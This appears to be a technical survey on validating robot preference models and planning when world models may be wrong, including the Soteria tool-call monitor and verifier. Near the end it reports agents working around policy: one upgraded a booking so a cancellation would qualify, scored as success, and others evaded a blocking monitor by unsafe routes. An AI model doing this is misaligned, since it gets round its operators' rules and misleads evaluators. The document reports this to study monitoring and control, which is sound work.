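The simplest check is to set aside some of the user's choices, build the preference model from the rest, and count how many of the set-aside choices it predicts. The bound used in world-model testing for samples with no errors applies here too. If the model predicts 20 new choices without an error, its error rate on similar choices is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 60 choices without an error, which is a lot to ask of one person.

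A perfect score may also be impossible. Suppose a random 10% of the user's answers don't reflect her real preferences. A model of her real preferences would then match only 90% of her recorded choices. Asking some questions twice helps to estimate this limit, because such a user would give the same answer both times in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If her answers agree much less often than that, a low score may be due more to her uncertainty than to errors in the model.

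A preference model can predict choices correctly even when one of its weights is wrong. In the kitchen example, a model with a penalty of 3 for a cup on the counter and a model with a penalty of 10 both predict that the user will accept two extra actions to avoid it. Their predictions differ only if the shelf is further away and using it takes, say, six extra actions. If the set-aside choices include no such case, they can't show which penalty is right.

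Past choices are also a poor guide when a preference has changed. CLIPR, the system that writes preferences as rules, accepts a new rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on past decisions. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed this check to catch misunderstandings and assume that preferences stay the same. If the user starts wanting hot drinks in winter, a correct new rule can fail the check because it disagrees with her summer choices. Giving recent choices more weight would help, but it would also make the model more sensitive to a single odd answer.

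### Showing plans and confirming rules

An engineer can also show the user two plans and ask which she prefers. To find a wrong weight, the engineer should choose plans that the competing weights rank differently, such as one that uses the counter and one that uses the distant shelf. To find an omitted consideration, the engineer should instead choose plans that the model rates about equally but that leave the kitchen in different states. If the user strongly objects to one, the model is missing a consideration that matters to her.

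People often find it easier to react to an example than to list their preferences in advance. Tsaknakis and colleagues tested a similar idea on text summaries with a simulated user. When the user saw a draft each time and could comment on it instead of only answering questions, success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. The researchers caution that real users rarely stay that involved, and the simulated user could compare each draft with a complete list of its preferences.

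Comparisons can't reveal a flaw that both plans share. If the robot puts the cup on the counter in both plans, the user may choose the faster one and never mention the chicken. Comparisons also take time, as the participants with paralysis found.

Reading rules is quicker. A user who sees "always serve drinks cold" may say that she didn't mean tea, which corrects an overly broad rule before it affects any decisions. But people can agree with a sensible general rule without thinking of the cases where it fails, and they can't object to a rule that isn't on the list. In the CLIPR study, nearly all participants approved of their rules, but decisions based on those rules were wrong about one time in seven. Asking the user to confirm a few decisions as well as the rules would expose some of these failures.

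After the user confirms a preference, checking whether the robot follows it requires a different test. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores task completion and preference following separately in 312 simulated tasks. For example, a robot might complete a task by putting a mug on the table but leave the handle facing the wrong way. Programs measure quantities such as the robot's distance from an object it should avoid, and a vision model checks details such as how the robot holds a mug. Current robot control models had trouble following preferences they hadn't trained on. The benchmark leaves out preferences that the robot would have to infer from past behaviour and those that no program can measure, so it can't detect a preference model that is wrong about the user.

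### Critics that watch the robot

Some bad behaviour is easier to recognize in action than to describe in a rule. A robot may hand over scissors with the points towards the person, or pull a cupboard door so hard that it strains the hinge. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, could notice such behaviour in videos. They recorded household tasks, mostly with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper, and built 114 test cases. Each case paired a video of a task completed in an undesirable way with one of the task done well. GPT-4V then commented on up to 30 frames from each video.

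The critic caught 69% of the problems that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. But it found fault with 93% of the bad videos and 94% of the good ones, so a complaint alone didn't help tell them apart. A robot that kept revising its behaviour until the critic found no fault might never finish.

Most of GPT-4V's mistakes were about what had happened in the video rather than what people like. When a person told it which of the events it mentioned hadn't occurred, 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid and it correctly passed 98% of the good videos, though it caught slightly fewer problems. When GPT-4 read a written account of each bad video, it found the undesirable step in 110 of 114 cases. The written accounts made this easier because the people who wrote them had already picked out the important events.

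GPT-4V did better at choosing between videos, preferring the good one to the bad one 96% of the time. But when both were good or both were bad, it still ranked one lower, citing a flaw that wasn't there. A critic like this could help reject a clumsy plan when a better one is available, but an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop improving a plan.

These results date from January 2024, and newer models probably misread fewer videos. But Guan and colleagues tested only preferences that most people share, and better vision wouldn't remove that limit. A critic that read every video correctly could flag the scissors, but it would need information about this user's raw chicken to flag a cup on the counter.

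## Planning with a model that may still be wrong

A model can pass its acceptance test and still contain errors. An ordinary planner treats every line of the model as true. Other planners account for possible errors when choosing a plan, and a robot or software agent can also look for signs of an error while carrying out the plan.

### Choosing the plan that works in most candidate models

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) is about models whose writers can't complete them but know where the gaps are. The writer marks preconditions and effects that may or may not be real, so K marks give 2^K complete *candidate models*.

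*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives each mark a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is the domain writer's estimate of how likely the condition is to be real, and it defaults to ½. If the marks are independent, a candidate model's probability is the product of w for every marked condition it includes and 1 − w for every one it leaves out. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches the goal.

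Suppose the kitchen robot has a new gripper. The engineer doesn't know whether it can lift a plate with a cup on it, so she adds (clear ?x) as a possible precondition of "pick-up", with a weight of 0.6. The gripper may also be unable to grip cups, so she adds another possible precondition, (flat ?x), which is true of the plate but not the cup, with a weight of 0.2.

The short plan is to lift the plate with the cup on it, put it in the microwave and heat it. The long plan is to move the cup to the counter first.

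| Real preconditions | Probability | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | works | works |
| (clear ?x) only | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | fails | works |
| (flat ?x) only | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | works | fails |
| both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | fails | fails |

The short plan has a robustness of 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The long plan has a robustness of 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80 but takes two more actions. With default weights, both plans would have a robustness of 0.5, so the choice depends on the engineer's estimates.

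The table assumes that a plan fails as soon as one action does. Nguyen and colleagues assume instead that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. The long plan then also works in the third row, because the robot fails to grip the cup and goes on to lift the plate with the cup on it. This raises the plan's robustness to 0.88. The assumption lets a planner include backup actions, but it is wrong for actions that do damage when they fail. For example, in the last row the robot would knock the cup off the plate.

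Uncertainty about a fact differs from randomness in outcomes. Trying again may help if a gripper sometimes slips, but every attempt will fail if the gripper can't hold cups. A planner that treated its uncertainty about whether the gripper can hold cups as a chance of slipping would keep retrying in both cases.

With 20 marks, there are more than a million candidates. The 2017 paper proves that computing robustness is #P-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The paper's planner, PISA, uses robustness to guide a partly random search. In most of the domains tested, PISA found better plans in less time than an existing planner for incomplete models.

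An extension called CPISA also uses records of plans that worked, which can rule out candidates. For example, if the robot has already lifted a cup with the new gripper, the last two rows of the table are ruled out, and the long plan's robustness becomes 1. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) also uses examples from users to weight the candidates.

All of this assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. If nobody thought to include a rule against metal in the microwave, a plan that puts the cup with the metal rim there can have a robustness of 1, because every candidate permits it.

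### Treating a stated preference as evidence

A planner can handle doubt about preferences in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, so a reward may be a poor guide elsewhere. The method assumes that

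P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V measures how good the behaviour produced by the stated reward is under the true reward, in the situations the designer had in mind. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who expects a robot to cross dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot later encounters lava. The stated reward doesn't show whether the designer wanted the robot to avoid lava, because a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass as one that ignores it. The robot samples several plausible rewards and takes the path with the highest worst-case score across them, which goes around the lava.

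Averaging the plausible rewards would lose this caution, because it amounts to planning with a single reward again. Suppose an engineer wrote the kitchen's preference model for homes where nobody cuts raw meat on the counter. In a new home, there is a 10% chance that the user minds a cup there as much as ten extra actions. The penalties for warming the plate are:

| | Cup on counter | Cup on distant shelf |
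|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind (90%) | 5 | 7 |
| She minds (10%) | 15 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 |
| Worst case | 15 | 7 |

A planner that uses the average chooses the counter, and one that uses the worst case chooses the shelf. The cautious planner takes two unnecessary actions in nine homes out of ten and saves the equivalent of 8 actions in the tenth, so on average it does worse by one action. If the possible penalty were above 20, the planner that uses the average would choose the shelf too. Worst-case planning is most useful when nobody trusts the probabilities.

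Risk-averse planning can also make a robot overly cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Adding one far-fetched reward to the sample can change the plan, and so can the choice of baseline outcome for comparing the others. If staying put counts as zero under every reward, a robot that is very uncertain about the reward tends not to move at all. The researchers expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

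In tests on simulated maps, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It did much worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. Working from the classifier's output instead of the raw sensor readings made it harder to infer the plausible rewards and how uncertain they were. The reward designers were also simulated. The method can't work well unless the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward.

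### Candidates from a language model

Nguyen and colleagues expect a human expert to mark the doubtful conditions. When a language model writes the world model, an engineer can identify these conditions in several ways. The engineer can ask the model to define the same action repeatedly. If six of ten drafts of "pick-up" include (clear ?x), the planner can treat it as a possible precondition with a weight of 0.6. The engineer can also ask several language models. According to *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a 2024 system by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn does this, then measures how closely each candidate action matches the original description. A third method is to ask the language model how sure it is of each condition. When GPT-4 predicted people's choices, its stated certainty was a useful guide, though the model was rarely very certain.

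Repeated drafts measure how consistently a language model writes something, not how likely it is to be right. Suppose the real kitchen requires (clear ?x), but the language model omits it from 98% of its drafts. The probability that all ten drafts omit it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If they do, the condition is never marked, and the planner gives the three-action plan full robustness. GPT-4 did leave out this condition in 2023, and newer models made a similar mistake with rings on pegs. Asking several language models helps only if they make different mistakes, and they may not, because they learn from much of the same text.

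A second prediction is more useful if it comes from different evidence. Song and Cai pair a language model with a small neural network trained on real transitions. Both predict which items an action will change. If their predictions differ a lot, the language model is given the network's prediction and can revise its own or choose another action. In live tests on four kinds of planning task, this reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini's predicted statuses that were wrong from 17.6% to 3.5%, and used about 20% more tokens. On paths through a database of linked facts, the share fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%.

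This is weak evidence that disagreement itself predicts error. The language model also saw the network's predictions before making its own, so it may have just copied a more accurate source. The experiment doesn't show whether disagreement among drafts from one language model would work as well. Training such a network for a new kitchen also requires first recording what happens there.

### Comparing predictions with observations

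Once a plan is running, the simplest check is to compare the state the model predicted with the state the sensors report. Some differences don't matter. After the robot has moved the cup, the rest of the five-action plan requires only that the hand is empty and that the plate is clear and on the counter, so the robot can carry on even if the cup has ended up in the sink. Planners find these conditions by working backwards from the goal, a calculation called *regression*. Muise (2014) uses it to build a monitor that tolerates many more unexpected states than earlier ones did.

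If a fact the plan depends on is false, the system can make a new plan from the observed state. This is enough when the cause was an accident, such as someone putting a spoon on the plate. If the world model was wrong, the new plan may repeat the error, so the system should also correct the model. *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) describes a system that records its current hypotheses about each action, includes them when it prompts the language model for new actions to try, and filters out action sequences that have already failed.

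The candidate models can help the robot decide when to stop. Suppose the new gripper tries twice to lift the cup and fails both times. Only the last two rows of the first table remain possible, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.12. The chance that the robot can lift the plate with the cup on it is therefore 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40, or lower if one weakness in the gripper causes both problems. If the engineer requires a robustness of 0.8, the robot should stop and ask for help.

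### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines checks before and during execution for agents that use software tools, such as an airline's booking system. Each tool has a contract that states its preconditions and what must be true of its result, so the contracts serve as a world model. Separate rules cover the order of calls. For example, the agent must check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of a booking before cancelling it.

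The system works as follows:

1. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's documents, and people check and complete them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.
2. For each request, the language model writes a plan with branches, such as what to do if the booking is more than 24 hours old.
3. A program verifier checks that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every branch obeys the rules. If the check fails, the language model gets an explanation and up to eight more attempts.
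4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide. A monitor examines each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent then looks for another route in the plan.
5. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the contract. If they don't match, the contract is wrong and the verifier's result is no longer reliable, so the system stops.

The agent may depart from the plan, for example to look up a second booking, as long as it breaks no rule. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

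He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. The last three columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Benchmark | Completed, no safeguards | Without violations, no safeguards | Without violations, best rival safeguard | Without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
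| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any of the four models, but this is limited evidence because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. In retail, Opus without safeguards often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human, whereas the plan specified which change to make.

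The gains are uneven. If violations are ignored, Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 both completed fewer file and document tasks with Soteria than without any safeguards. Over five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rival monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost about two to seven times as much per task as an agent without safeguards on the airline and retail tasks, though it cost less on files and documents.

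Checking plans in advance did little on its own. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verification reduced violations from 13 to 10 and raised success from 44% to 46%. Reusable sub-plans raised success to 50%, and the monitor raised it to 60%. But blocking calls without offering an alternative can also fail badly. Dantas and colleagues describe a single study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to act.

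### Errors found too late

Soteria checks preconditions before a call but can check the result only afterwards. Suppose a tool cancels a whole booking when its contract specifies that it cancels one flight. The monitor will detect the mismatch and stop the agent, but only after the booking is gone. The same problem arises with sending an email, deleting a file or blending food. Replanning starts from the state the error left, and the goal may be unreachable from there.

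An agent can break some rules by leaving out a step, and the breach isn't complete until the run ends. For example, one rule in the files benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce it. Soteria's verifier can enforce it by rejecting any plan with a branch that writes a file and doesn't read it back.

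Other errors never produce a mismatch because the rules don't cover them. In one airline task, an agent without safeguards upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the airline's policy doesn't permit. The agent still received full credit on the benchmark. Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any booking that is in business class when the agent looks it up, so this rule alone wouldn't prevent this workaround.

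The order of actions can limit the damage. Trying to grip the cup is harmless and settles one of the engineer's two doubts, so the robot should do it before it risks lifting a loaded plate. An engineer can also require a higher robustness, or a person's approval, before any action that can't be undone. But someone has to mark those actions in the model, and a language model that doesn't know a tool cancels whole bookings may not mark that tool.
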